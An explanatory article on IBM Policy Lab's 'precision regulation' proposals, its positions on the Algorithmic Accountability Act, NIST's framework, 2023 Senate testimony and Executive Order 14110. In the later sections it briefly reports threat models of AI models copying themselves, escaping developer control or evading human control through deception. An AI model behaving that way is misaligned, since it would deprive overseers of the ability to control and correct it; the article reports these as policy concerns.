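# IBM Policy Lab's positions on US federal AI legislation and Executive Order 14110

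## The Policy Lab's 2020 proposal and the debate over algorithmic accountability

IBM, the American computing company, has published proposals on technology law through the IBM Policy Lab since late 2019. The Lab's main idea on artificial intelligence is "precision regulation", which means regulating specific uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with stricter rules where the risk of harm is greater. IBM has since proposed versions of this idea to Congress, the White House and federal agencies.

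Those bodies use different instruments. A bill is a proposal in Congress that binds nobody until both chambers pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto). It lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of its two-year term. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote, but it can rest only on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes give the president, and a later president can revoke it. A request for comment, which is weaker than either, asks the public for views before an agency writes a report, guidance or a rule.

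### The Lab and its directors

IBM (2020) announced the Lab on January 22, 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, hosted a panel on regulation and trust. According to VentureBeat, the Lab had started quietly the previous November. Its two directors were Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, who led IBM's European Union affairs team, and Ryan Hagemann in Washington. Hagemann came from think tanks, where he had written about "soft law", meaning guidance and standards that shape conduct without binding force.

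Both men belonged to IBM's Government and Regulatory Affairs team. The Lab is therefore better understood as the publishing arm of a lobbying department than as a research institute, although IBM also promised studies and meetings with outside experts.

Outsiders can hardly tell how active the Lab still is. In April 2026, IBM's policy home page still carried the Lab's name and a sign-up form for a newsletter by both directors, but the newest post shown was from January 2024. A 2024 conference biography, BBB Programs' *Ryan Hagemann*, still listed Hagemann as co-director. The staff list on IBM's *Government and Regulatory Affairs* page, whose text seems to date from the same year, includes Leclerc but not Hagemann, and the page doesn't mention the Lab.

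### Why IBM asked for rules

Christopher Padilla, then IBM's vice president for government affairs, told two Bloomberg reporters that if companies refused all regulation or simply waited, governments would probably react to some future scandal with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, described IBM's aim as rules stricter than industry would write alone but looser than governments might impose. Padilla also thought that complying with standards could become a selling point and perhaps reduce a company's legal liability. The timing fits this account, since that same month the White House had told federal agencies to avoid burdensome controls on AI, while the European Commission was weighing binding requirements for high-risk sectors.

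IBM backed its proposal with a survey it commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. In it, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "precision regulation" of technology, and fewer than 10% in either region wanted broad regulation. These figures deserve little weight because IBM was testing its own label for the policy it proposed. The answers on particular rules are more informative. About two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans supported regulations such as risk assessments, bias testing before deployment and notice that an AI system is helping to make a decision.

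### What the paper proposed

In IBM's three-page paper *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Hagemann and Leclerc base their proposal on three pillars. The first is accountability, which should depend on how risky an application is and on a company's role in it. The second is transparency about where companies deploy AI, how they use it and why it reaches particular results. The third is fairness and security, which require tests for bias before deployment and, where appropriate, during use.

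The requirements then depend on the level of risk, which each company would determine in an initial assessment. The company would consider the harm that the intended use could do, the degree of automation (and so of human involvement), and whether the end user relies substantially on the system. The proposal includes no list of high-risk uses and no numerical threshold. It regulates uses because the same model could be low-risk when it sorts support tickets and high-risk when it sorts loan applications.

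The proposal's weakness is that companies rate the risk of their own systems and have a reason to rate it low. Hagemann and Leclerc want firms to document assessments of high-risk systems in detail, make them auditable and keep them for a minimum period. Low-risk systems would need only a cursory appraisal. A company that wrongly classifies a system as low-risk would therefore also avoid the record-keeping that might have exposed the mistake.

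The paper also divides companies by role. Providers contribute research, tools and APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another). Owners train, manage, control, operate or own the models in commercial use. A firm can be both. Hagemann and Leclerc argue that responsibility should fall on whichever has better control over privacy, civil liberties and the prevention of harm in a given setting.

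In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a program that scores job applications. An employer trains the program on records of its own past hires and interviews only the applicants with high scores. The software company is the provider and the employer is the owner. All three factors indicate high risk, because a bad score can cost someone a job, no recruiter reads the low-scoring applications, and the employer depends on the scores.

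1. Designate a lead AI ethics official. Both firms appoint someone who answers for internal guidance and oversees the risk assessments, perhaps through an ethics board.
2. Apply different rules to different risks. Both firms make the initial assessment. Because the risk is high, a detailed one follows, with records that an auditor could check.
3. Disclose the AI. Applicants learn that software scores them and for what purpose. Neither firm has to reveal source code or trade secrets.
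4. Explain the AI. The firms keep audit trails for the input and training data. The employer can tell a rejected applicant how and why the program reached its score, and makes available, in terms the applicant can follow, such things as confidence measures and error analysis.
5. Test the AI for bias. The software company tests before the sale. The employer tests before and during use, since a model that learns from past hires can pick up past prejudice, and it remains responsible for obeying employment and anti-discrimination law.

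### Law, standards and the safe harbor

The proposal would create less law than the word "regulation" suggests. Hagemann and Leclerc write that it is "past time to move from principles to policy", and they want required disclosure to be the default for many companies. They also insist that anti-discrimination law should still apply when AI is involved. On bias testing, however, they argue that governments can get good results without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Companies would instead follow agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. The paper describes a "market environment" that favors appointing an ethics official. It does not name an enforcing agency, a penalty or an outside auditor.

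Under this scheme, governments would get existing bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, to convene the people who write standards. They would help pay for testbeds where companies, academics and affected communities evaluate AI together. They would also reward companies that voluntarily adopt recognized standards, for instance with a liability safe harbor, which would offer different levels of legal protection depending on whether and how a company follows the standards and certifies that it does.

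For the employer in the example, a safe harbor might mean lower damages, or a defense in court, if a rejected applicant sued. The argument for it is that testing and certification cost money, so few companies may adopt a voluntary standard that brings no reward. The objection is that a certificate mostly shows that a company followed a procedure. A certified tool can still reject qualified people, and protecting the employer then leaves them with less legal recourse. Hagemann and Leclerc do not specify which legal claims the safe harbor would cover. They also write that discriminatory outcomes are never acceptable, which would be hard to reconcile with a safe harbor that covered discrimination claims.

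Sixteen months later the Lab asked for firmer law. In a May 2021 essay on bias, Dortch and Hobson, a policy executive and a research director at IBM, urged governments to require assessments and bias testing for high-risk systems. They also wanted a channel for consumer complaints and limits to prevent high-risk AI from being used for mass surveillance and racial discrimination. That September, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, its AI ethics leader, restated part of this in *IBM Response to NIST RFI* (2021), writing that any requirement for impact assessments before deployment should focus on the owners of the high-risk systems with the greatest potential for harm.

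This was a change from 2020, when both providers and owners were to assess their systems. It also suited IBM's business, since IBM would often be the provider. Montgomery and Rossi noted that many of IBM's products are general-purpose tools that clients train with their own data.

The definitions also changed. In 2020, anyone who trained a model for commercial use counted as an owner. By 2021, providers were those who "design and develop" AI systems, and owners were those who "adopt and deploy" them. Suppose the software company in the example trains the scoring model itself and sells it ready to use. It is both a provider and an owner under the 2020 wording but only a provider under the 2021 wording, so the required assessment falls on the employer, who may know little about how the model was developed. IBM called for required assessments again in 2023, then turned to voluntary ones in 2025.

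### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Democrats in Congress had already proposed requiring assessments by law. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. According to Engadget, the bill would have required larger companies to test their algorithms, fix any that were inaccurate or discriminatory, and study how well their systems protected personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have written the rules. The bill failed, and the sponsors introduced an updated version in 2022, Biometric Update reported. Another version followed in September 2023, when Wyden's office stressed that it also applied to generative AI.

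Wyden and seven other senators introduced the current Senate bill in June 2025, and Clarke introduced a House bill that September. LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, listed the Senate bill as in committee in September 2026. The House bill, whose 31 sponsors were all Democrats, was in committee in August 2026. No version has become law.

Like IBM's paper, the Senate text of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* sets its scope by how a system is used. It covers "critical decisions", meaning those with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things like education, employment, credit, healthcare or housing. The FTC would have two years to write regulations, which would take effect two years later.

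The bill would cover a company that uses an automated system to help make critical decisions if the company had more than $50 million in average annual receipts or more than $250 million in equity value. It would also cover a smaller company that used identifying information about more than a million consumers, households or devices to develop or deploy such systems. Vendors would face lower thresholds of $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value, but only if they reasonably expected one of the larger companies to use their system for critical decisions.

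The impact assessment is far more specific than anything in the 2020 paper. Before deployment, a company would describe the old way of making the decision and its known failures, as a baseline for the new system. It would then keep testing the system, compare its results in the field with those in the laboratory, and look for differences in performance by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics. It would record where its data came from, whether people can contest a decision or opt out, and whom it consulted. It would have to try to remove or reduce likely serious harms, and explain in writing why it left any in place.

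Under the bill, each company would send the FTC a summary report before deploying a new system and every year afterward, but could keep the full assessment private. The FTC would use the summaries to build a searchable public repository listing the company's name, the kind of decision involved and any link to instructions for contesting it. The FTC would gain a Bureau of Technology with at least 50 staff and could add 25 people to its consumer enforcement division. State attorneys general could also sue, but individuals such as rejected applicants could not, because the bill contains no private right of action. State and local laws would remain in force.

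For the hiring tool, the two schemes differ most in who must do the work. The bill defines "deploy" to include offering a system for sale, so the software company and a large employer would both have to assess and report. That is closer to IBM's 2020 position than to its 2021 position. But Hagemann and Leclerc proposed duties for all companies, whereas the bill could leave out small employers and vendors that sell only to them. Much of IBM's exposure under the bill would depend on what it "reasonably expects" clients to do with its general-purpose tools. The bill exempts passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage.

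IBM has made no known public statement on any version of the bill, and this silence is not evidence of support or opposition. The closest thing to a statement is the view of a trade association, BSA | The Software Alliance. BSA (2022) agreed with the "core proposition" that organizations that develop and use high-risk AI should have to perform impact assessments. It said the mechanics needed "fine tuning" so that the law clearly targeted high-risk systems and divided duties sensibly between developers and deployers. BSA (2023) again called required assessments the right overall approach but questioned how workable the new bill would be in practice.

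IBM has close ties to BSA. It lists BSA among the groups it pays at least $50,000 a year, and Leclerc has chaired BSA's policy committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But IBM says on its *Positions and associations* page that its views may sometimes differ from those of its associations, so BSA's verdict on the bill can't be assumed to be IBM's.

The privacy group EPIC (2025) has backed the bill since 2019. In a statement published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said that opaque algorithms screen people for jobs, housing and loans, often without their knowledge, and that companies rarely answer for discriminatory results. On that view, a voluntary standard would not solve the problem, because the companies that most need checking are the least likely to adopt it.

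### IBM's advice to NIST

While the bill was pending in Congress, NIST was writing an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The 2020 paper had proposed this kind of work for the agency, and IBM commented on the framework twice.

In the first letter, Montgomery and Rossi accepted NIST's list of the qualities that make AI trustworthy. They mainly asked NIST to settle how companies should assess risk at each stage of development before tying that method to technical questions such as explainability, because AI risk is spread across many parties. One company may build a system alone, or an integrator may assemble it from several vendors' parts, and some dangers appear only once a customer uses it. They recommended that NIST draw on existing soft law, including a Federal Reserve guide to the risks of banks' statistical models. They also wanted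 "governance" to mean the testing and monitoring of a company's own safeguards rather than formal regulatory oversight.

In *IBM Response to NIST RFI*, Padilla (2022) praised NIST's first draft and asked for three changes. The first was a small change to the definition of risk. NIST had defined risk by adverse impacts and their likelihood, and Padilla wanted the definition to include their magnitude. A music service that often recommends the wrong song is less dangerous than a medical system that rarely recommends the wrong drug.

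Padilla's second request was that NIST use the terms "provider" and "owner". NIST's draft had a category of "AI system stakeholders" that covered nearly everyone from designer to buyer and overlapped with "operators and evaluators". These labels did not make clear who had to do what. That criticism is fair, but the proposed terms are hard to reconcile with the first letter, in which Montgomery and Rossi warned NIST against artificial categories and recommended describing real functions, such as supplying training data. Padilla conceded that companies do not always fit neatly into one group and that responsibility should depend on what each one does.

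Padilla's third request, which has the largest consequences, asked NIST to separate risks within an organization's immediate control from broader risks to society, and to exclude the broader risks from the framework. Companies could then concentrate on harms that they can observe and are well placed to fix. But some harms are visible only in the aggregate. If a hundred employers use the same scoring program and it wrongly marks down the same applicants, each employer sees a few lost candidates, while the applicants are shut out of a whole job market. Padilla's division leaves unclear who would be responsible for noticing such harms.

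Padilla added that IBM favored transparency "over restrictions or overly prescriptive requirements", and proposed that people should know when they are dealing with AI and how its output will be used. Both letters recommended BSA's framework for managing bias, which includes a method for impact assessments. IBM thus promoted the method as a voluntary guide, while BSA told Congress that the assessments should be mandatory.

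### Who checks the assessment

Both IBM's paper and the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have companies examine themselves. The bill mentions independent auditing only as one way to consult outsiders. Another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took up independent auditing in 2023 with a request for comment on AI accountability. In its March 2024 report, the agency urged independent audits of high-risk systems. Someone with no stake in selling the hiring tool would then test its scores, which addresses the concern about companies grading their own risk.

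Even an independent auditor has to know or infer applicants' race to find out whether a program treats racial groups differently, and employers may lack that information or be unwilling to collect it. The 2025 bill allows a company to report that the demographic data are too sensitive to gather, and to use stand-ins such as ZIP codes if it documents the method. IBM's *Standards for protecting at-risk groups in AI bias auditing* (2022), which predates NTIA's inquiry, discusses such obstacles to bias audits and how to define data on protected groups. By 2024 IBM's government affairs team was recommending "regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their impacts" as part of regulatory frameworks, without specifying whether the auditor should be independent of the company.

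## Congress in 2023: existing regulators, liability and the AI Insight Forum

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring senators were asking whether such general-purpose systems needed their own rules. At a hearing on May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Montgomery of IBM, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry. All three wanted Congress to regulate AI, but only Montgomery opposed creating a new agency to do it.

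### Montgomery's testimony

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to build both desks and airplanes, but the rules for desks and airplanes depend on what the product is for, not on the tool. She asked Congress to regulate AI in the same way, through four elements:

1. Different rules for different risks. A system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment needs stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.
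2. Clearly defined risks. Official guidance would tell companies in advance which uses count as high-risk.
3. Transparency. Consumers should know when they are dealing with AI and whether they can reach a person instead. Developers should have to disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on.
4. Impact assessments. For high-risk uses, companies would have to show how their systems perform on tests for bias and how else they could affect the public, and attest that they had done this work.

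Official definitions would fix a weakness in the 2020 paper, which left each company to rate the risk of its own systems. A bank could hardly call its lending model low-risk if federal guidance listed credit decisions as high-risk. But companies would still test their own systems, since Montgomery did not ask for outside auditors.

She also opposed special rules for generative AI, calling it a "serious error" to regulate the technology apart from its applications. She argued that rules about uses would continue to apply as the technology changed. Her disclosure proposal doesn't quite fit that principle, because developers would have to disclose information about a model regardless of how it was used.

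In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Montgomery rejected the idea in her testimony, saying that people could still control existing systems. A World Economic Forum (2023) essay published the same month argued instead that a pause would do harm at a time when companies seemed to be investing less in AI ethics.

### A new agency and licenses

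Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out at the hearing that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a federal commission, and asked whether AI tools needed the same, according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023). Altman agreed at once. Montgomery said she had "some nuances" and wanted to build on existing regulators. When asked whether the country should have an agency for the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." She was less firm on licenses, saying that some tools might need one.

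The witnesses' positions over the whole hearing were as follows.

| Question | Montgomery | Altman | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency? | No, build on existing regulators | Yes | Yes, probably at cabinet level |
| Licenses? | Potentially, for some tools | Yes, above a threshold of capability | A safety review before mass release, like the one for new drugs |
| Who checks? | Companies assess high-risk uses and attest to it | Companies, the agency and independent auditors | Independent scientists, before and after release |
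| Six-month pause? | No, and it may be impractical | No, require models to pass safety standards instead | Hold back mass deployment until there is a good safety case |

Montgomery's main argument was that action on present harms should not wait for a new agency, because existing regulators had already declared that they could police AI in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, which Montgomery did not dispute.

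Her opposition to a new agency softened when Senator Booker, a sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, questioned her. Booker noted that several federal agencies deal specifically with cars, and asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. "Oh, absolutely," she said, though she went on to talk about giving government the skills and resources to regulate uses. At the hearing, she probably favored relying on existing agencies first, without ruling out a new one.

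Some senators doubted that a new agency would work. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said regulated industries usually end up controlling their regulators. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency without scientific expertise. His warning applies equally to IBM's approach, because a banking regulator with no one who understands machine learning would struggle to examine a bank's model.

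### A lending model and a restaurant chatbot

When a bank uses a model to score applicants for car loans, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits it from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, just as it does when a loan officer makes the decision. If the bank turns someone down, it generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, who is entitled to the specific reasons. If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to say so, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report.

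Several agencies enforce these duties. The bank's main federal supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, depending on its charter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees compliance with consumer law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Justice Department can sue over a pattern of discrimination, and a rejected applicant can also sue.

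Lending is therefore a strong case for IBM's view. Montgomery told the senators that AI "is not a shield" for a company that discriminates in lending. IBM's chief executive, Krishna, was still using the example in 2026. According to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he argued that banking regulators were always going to regulate the use of AI, for instance in payments, rather than treat it as a different technology.

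Even in lending, existing law leaves gaps. The two credit statutes don't require the bank to tell applicants that a model scored them, or to complete an impact assessment before using the model. Montgomery's proposals would add both duties. A software company that only supplies the model may not count as a creditor under the law. Federal rules also generally bar lenders from asking car-loan applicants about their race, which makes bias testing harder.

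Enforcement also depends on who is president. A lending model rarely uses race openly and is more likely to use a neutral-looking factor that disadvantages one group, which lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize disparate impact cases. The statutes remained, but loan applicants could expect less help from the agencies IBM wanted to rely on.

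The restaurant chatbot has no comparable set of supervisors, and arguably needs none. The FTC could act if the company deceived users, for example by presenting paid placements as impartial advice. Otherwise, a bad recommendation leads only to a disappointing dinner. Montgomery would mainly require the company to tell users that they are talking to AI. A year later, Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President* quoted her as saying that algorithms for credit and for restaurant recommendations "are not fundamentally different". She gave this as her reason for regulating how algorithms are used.

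That similarity also makes it harder to regulate AI by use. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out at the hearing that someone can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for something that amounts to election fraud, and she doubted that rules based on use could separate the two. The restaurant chatbot raises a milder version of the problem. If it runs on a general-purpose model, a customer can ask it whether a dish is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, and a low-risk product is then giving medical advice.

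### The written answers of June 2023

After the hearing, senators sent the witnesses further questions. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) repeated the four elements on June 5 and added three requests. She asked for a way to identify direct harms to consumers that no existing regulator has the power to remedy. She also asked for federal law to preempt state laws that address similar concerns, and for agencies with technical expertise to enforce the rules, without a private right of action.

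The search for gaps was a sensible addition because it addresses part of Coons's objection. Montgomery did not say who would run the search or what should happen if Congress failed to act on the results.

Montgomery's rejection of private suits was a response to Hawley, who had suggested in May that instead of creating an agency that industry might capture, Congress could let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company responsible. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow to be the main remedy but wanted to keep them available. When Blumenthal remarked that a duty of care would fit a private right of action, Montgomery replied, "No, that's exactly right," but she rejected private suits in her written answer three weeks later.

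Altman had told senators that AI needed a new liability framework. Montgomery disagreed because she thought the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, could settle most questions about who should pay for harm. She also opposed extending Section 230 to AI. That 1996 provision protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. IBM's position would thus have left AI companies with roughly the legal exposure they already had. Montgomery added that a national privacy law could include accountability rules for AI systems that make consequential decisions about people.

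### Krishna's three tenets

That autumn, Krishna summarized IBM's position in three tenets: regulate AI risk rather than AI algorithms, hold those who create and deploy AI accountable rather than giving them immunity from liability, and support open innovation rather than a licensing regime.

The text probably began as an IBM blog post in September or early October 2023. The earliest dated copy is Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023), published in the Philippines on October 10. In *IBM CEO*, a Politico interview from that month, the reporter mentioned a recent blog post with IBM's policy recommendations. An undated copy on a South African technology site, in which Krishna addresses "Congress and Administration", is probably closer to the original. It contains a warning about Section 230 that the Philippine version omits. IBM's message spread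 widely with little change. The Daily Tribune (2025), also in the Philippines, reported the same three tenets in April 2025.

Krishna supported the first tenet by citing semiconductors as a precedent. He wrote that the United States has never licensed the invention of chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. The comparison is imperfect because, since October 2022, US rules on exports to China have identified advanced chips partly by their computing performance, which is a property of the technology.

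He divided accountability by role. In his view, an employer that uses AI to choose staff should face discrimination charges like any other employer, and a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. He told Politico that this would expose IBM to legal risk too, but only to a limited extent because IBM mostly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce accountability. In late September IBM had accepted some liability by contract, promising to cover business customers accused of unintentionally infringing intellectual property rights through its generative AI.

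The third tenet hardened IBM's position on licensing. In May, Montgomery had accepted that some tools might need a license, but by October Krishna opposed any licensing regime. This set IBM apart from Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Does "accountable, not immune" hold up?

IBM's opposition to private suits is compatible with Krishna's slogan only on a narrow reading. Montgomery opposed a right to sue under a new AI law. Leaving out that right would not by itself cancel rights under older laws, so the rejected borrower could still sue the bank for discrimination. But if the new law required an impact assessment and the bank skipped it, the borrower could not sue over the omission. Only an agency could act, and if it had too few staff or other priorities, the bank would face no consequence.

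Preemption makes the problem more serious because Montgomery relied on the common law to assign liability, and in the United States the common law of negligence and defective products is mostly state law. Her phrase, state laws "addressing similar concerns", could mean only state AI statutes or also state court claims about AI. People could still bring negligence and defective product claims if Congress preempted only the statutes, but preempting the claims too would remove much of the liability that Krishna said companies should face.

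The 2020 safe harbor does not necessarily contradict the slogan. Krishna objected to a broad shield "irrespective of reasonable care", and Montgomery told Graham that IBM had long wanted liability to depend on a standard of reasonable care. Neither statement rules out a safe harbor that a company earns by following recognized standards. The important question is who decides whether the company was careful. In an ordinary lawsuit, a court can find that a company met the industry standard and should still have done more. A strong safe harbor could settle that question before the injured person reached court. Neither Krishna's text nor Montgomery's June list mentions the safe harbor, so IBM may have dropped the idea or just left it out.

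### The AI Insight Forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for teaching senators about AI. In July 2023 he described an alternative at IBM's Manhattan office, which Tech Brew's *Chuck Schumer seeks to understand AI before Congress regulates it* (2023) reported as a plan for nine forums with experts. Krishna spoke alongside him, according to FedScoop, and Schumer argued that even well-meaning companies would feel pressure to drop protections if their competitors had none.

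Schumer hosted the first forum in private on September 13 with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Krishna attended, along with the heads of companies including Meta, Google, Amazon and X. IBM had just joined the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety.

There is no public transcript of the forum's discussion, so outsiders cannot check what senators asked Krishna or how he replied. Senate Democrats published Schumer's prepared opening as *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum* and his comments to reporters as *TRANSCRIPT*. He called the discussion "unvarnished" and said that everyone had learned from everybody else. In a later statement on President Biden's executive order, carried in ChannelDrive's *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Krishna said of the forum only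 that IBM was pleased to take part as it advocated a risk-based approach.

Critics objected to the AI Insight Forum's guest list and secrecy. The day before the forum, Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, complained that the government was limiting who took part in the conversation. Hawley stayed away and objected to closing the meeting to the public. Two weeks after IBM's chief executive attended, Montgomery made a related complaint in Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* (2023), saying that "a handful of companies" should not write the rules.

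Later forums included more outsiders, though sometimes only a few. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 13 labor union representatives among the 127 participants in the first seven forums. The ninth, on national security, had 21 participants, including two from civil society groups and one from a union. Miller had to reconstruct much of the discussion at that forum and others from interviews with people who attended.

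In May 2024 the four hosts published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap of suggestions for Senate committees. The senators wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply effectively to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps, much as Montgomery had proposed. They supported a federal privacy law and the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data that Krishna had also endorsed. They did not propose a new AI regulator or a general licensing regime.

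Most of this matched what IBM wanted, but many companies and trade groups wanted the same things, so the similarity doesn't prove that IBM caused it. On liability, the senators only asked committees to consider whether developers and deployers needed new or clearer standards. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when PYMNTS reported on the debate in 2026.

### Dangers that exist before anyone chooses a use

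Rules based on use rely on someone responsible choosing the use. When a bank decides to score loans with AI, its regulator knows where to find it, and the bank can assess the system in advance. But if a developer trains a general model that turns out to be able to help design a new pathogen, that capability exists before any bank or hospital adopts the model, and a terrorist who gets access to it will not comply with a requirement to assess its impact.

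Altman proposed licensing as a way to deal with this. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and said a license might be required for models that could help create "novel biological agents." A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easier to apply but less accurate, he said, and the government would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. Marcus worried about what people add to a model after release, citing AutoGPT, which outsiders had built to give a language model access to source code and the internet. Malo Bourgon, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Miller that systems able to function outside their intended design carry a basic risk of their own.

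IBM's leaders acknowledged such dangers but gave them less weight. Montgomery said in September 2023 that regulators had "far more important near-term issues" to address. The following month, Krishna said that AI would not take over from humanity for at least a few decades (Gordon and Murray, 2023, *Tech CEOs differ on AI*). But he also told the *Sunday Times* that the misuse of AI for bioterrorism and cyberattacks was "a good topic to worry about" (Armitage, 2023). That danger does not depend on AI taking over, and rules for lenders and employers would not address it.

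Krishna's main argument against licensing was that it would hurt competition. He said licenses would raise costs, which would put small companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage and strengthen the few leading firms. Marcus, who wanted an agency, also warned at the hearing that rules could be so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Krishna's argument also suited IBM, which sold AI to businesses and was not a leading maker of general chatbots, just as licensing might have suited OpenAI.

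Altman responded by proposing to license only the most capable models and leave startups and most open-source work alone. This would reduce the burden on small developers, except those whose models crossed the threshold. If such a developer published its model's weights, nobody could recall the copies, so a regulator would have to decide whether to license the model before its release.

Krishna's second tenet offers a partial alternative, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test its models first. That incentive weakens when the harm could far exceed the company's assets, or when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model. Congress could also require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results, without making them get permission to release a model. Krishna's objections to licensing are much weaker against such a rule, and Montgomery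 had already accepted that developers should have to disclose how their models perform.

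## Executive Order 14110: IBM's response and the rules that followed

President Biden created a reporting rule of this type on October 30, 2023, without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government but did not require them to seek its permission. The order also covered the government's own use of AI, assigned tasks to existing regulators and opened an inquiry into open weights, which are published model parameters that anyone can download and run.

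### Reports on the largest models

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible applications. They also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if the product included safeguards.

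The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies would describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order used computing power as a proxy for danger, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

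This part of the order regulated the model itself. A company that crossed the computing threshold had to file reports even if it meant to use the model only to sort support tickets. In Yahoo Finance's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, Krishna compared regulating AI technology to regulating dial-up modems in 1995, and a computing threshold is close to the kind of rule he opposed. The order aimed to manage risk, which IBM also says it wants to do, but unlike IBM, it also counted dangers that exist before anyone chooses a use for the model.

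A nearby provision concerned IBM's business more directly because IBM sells cloud computing. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers train large models on their machines.

### Federal agencies and existing regulators

The instructions on the government's own AI most closely matched precision regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would set minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. An agency that used AI to decide who gets benefits would therefore have to do more testing than one that used it to summarize memos.

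The order's tasks for existing regulators also suited IBM's approach. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might expose it to failures and attacks. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on AI-specific cybersecurity risks. The Department of Homeland Security was to build NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. The White House would then coordinate steps to make parts of those guidelines mandatory, so the framework might have become binding in one sector after another.

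But the order had the least force over the regulators that IBM's argument depended on most. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, including the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and all three federal bank supervisors, so Biden could only encourage them to act. For the bank that scores car loans, he encouraged the consumer bureau to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias.

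### What IBM had already promised

On September 12, 2023, seven weeks before the order, IBM signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI, along with Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Google and five other companies had signed in July. The signers promised to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish their systems' capabilities and limits. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

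Most of these promises concern models rather than particular uses, so IBM had accepted model-level duties, provided they were voluntary. The commitments carried no penalties of their own, although the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. They also called for outside testers, which IBM's 2020 paper had not done.

### Krishna's statement and the CNBC interview

Krishna attended the White House event on October 30 and issued a short statement, which ChannelDrive carried in full. He began by saying that the government's "massive purchasing power can set the bar" for trustworthy AI. This is a reasonable argument, because a company that has to test a product for federal buyers will often sell the tested version to everyone. It was also a sales pitch, since two paragraphs later Krishna described IBM as "uniquely positioned" to help agencies adopt AI.

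He was more guarded about safety. He welcomed the order's support for research on the risks of foundation models, and said the best way to address safety concerns was open innovation, in which many developers and academics can examine the technology. He also welcomed Congress's interest and said IBM advocated risk-based regulation with "firm guardrails".

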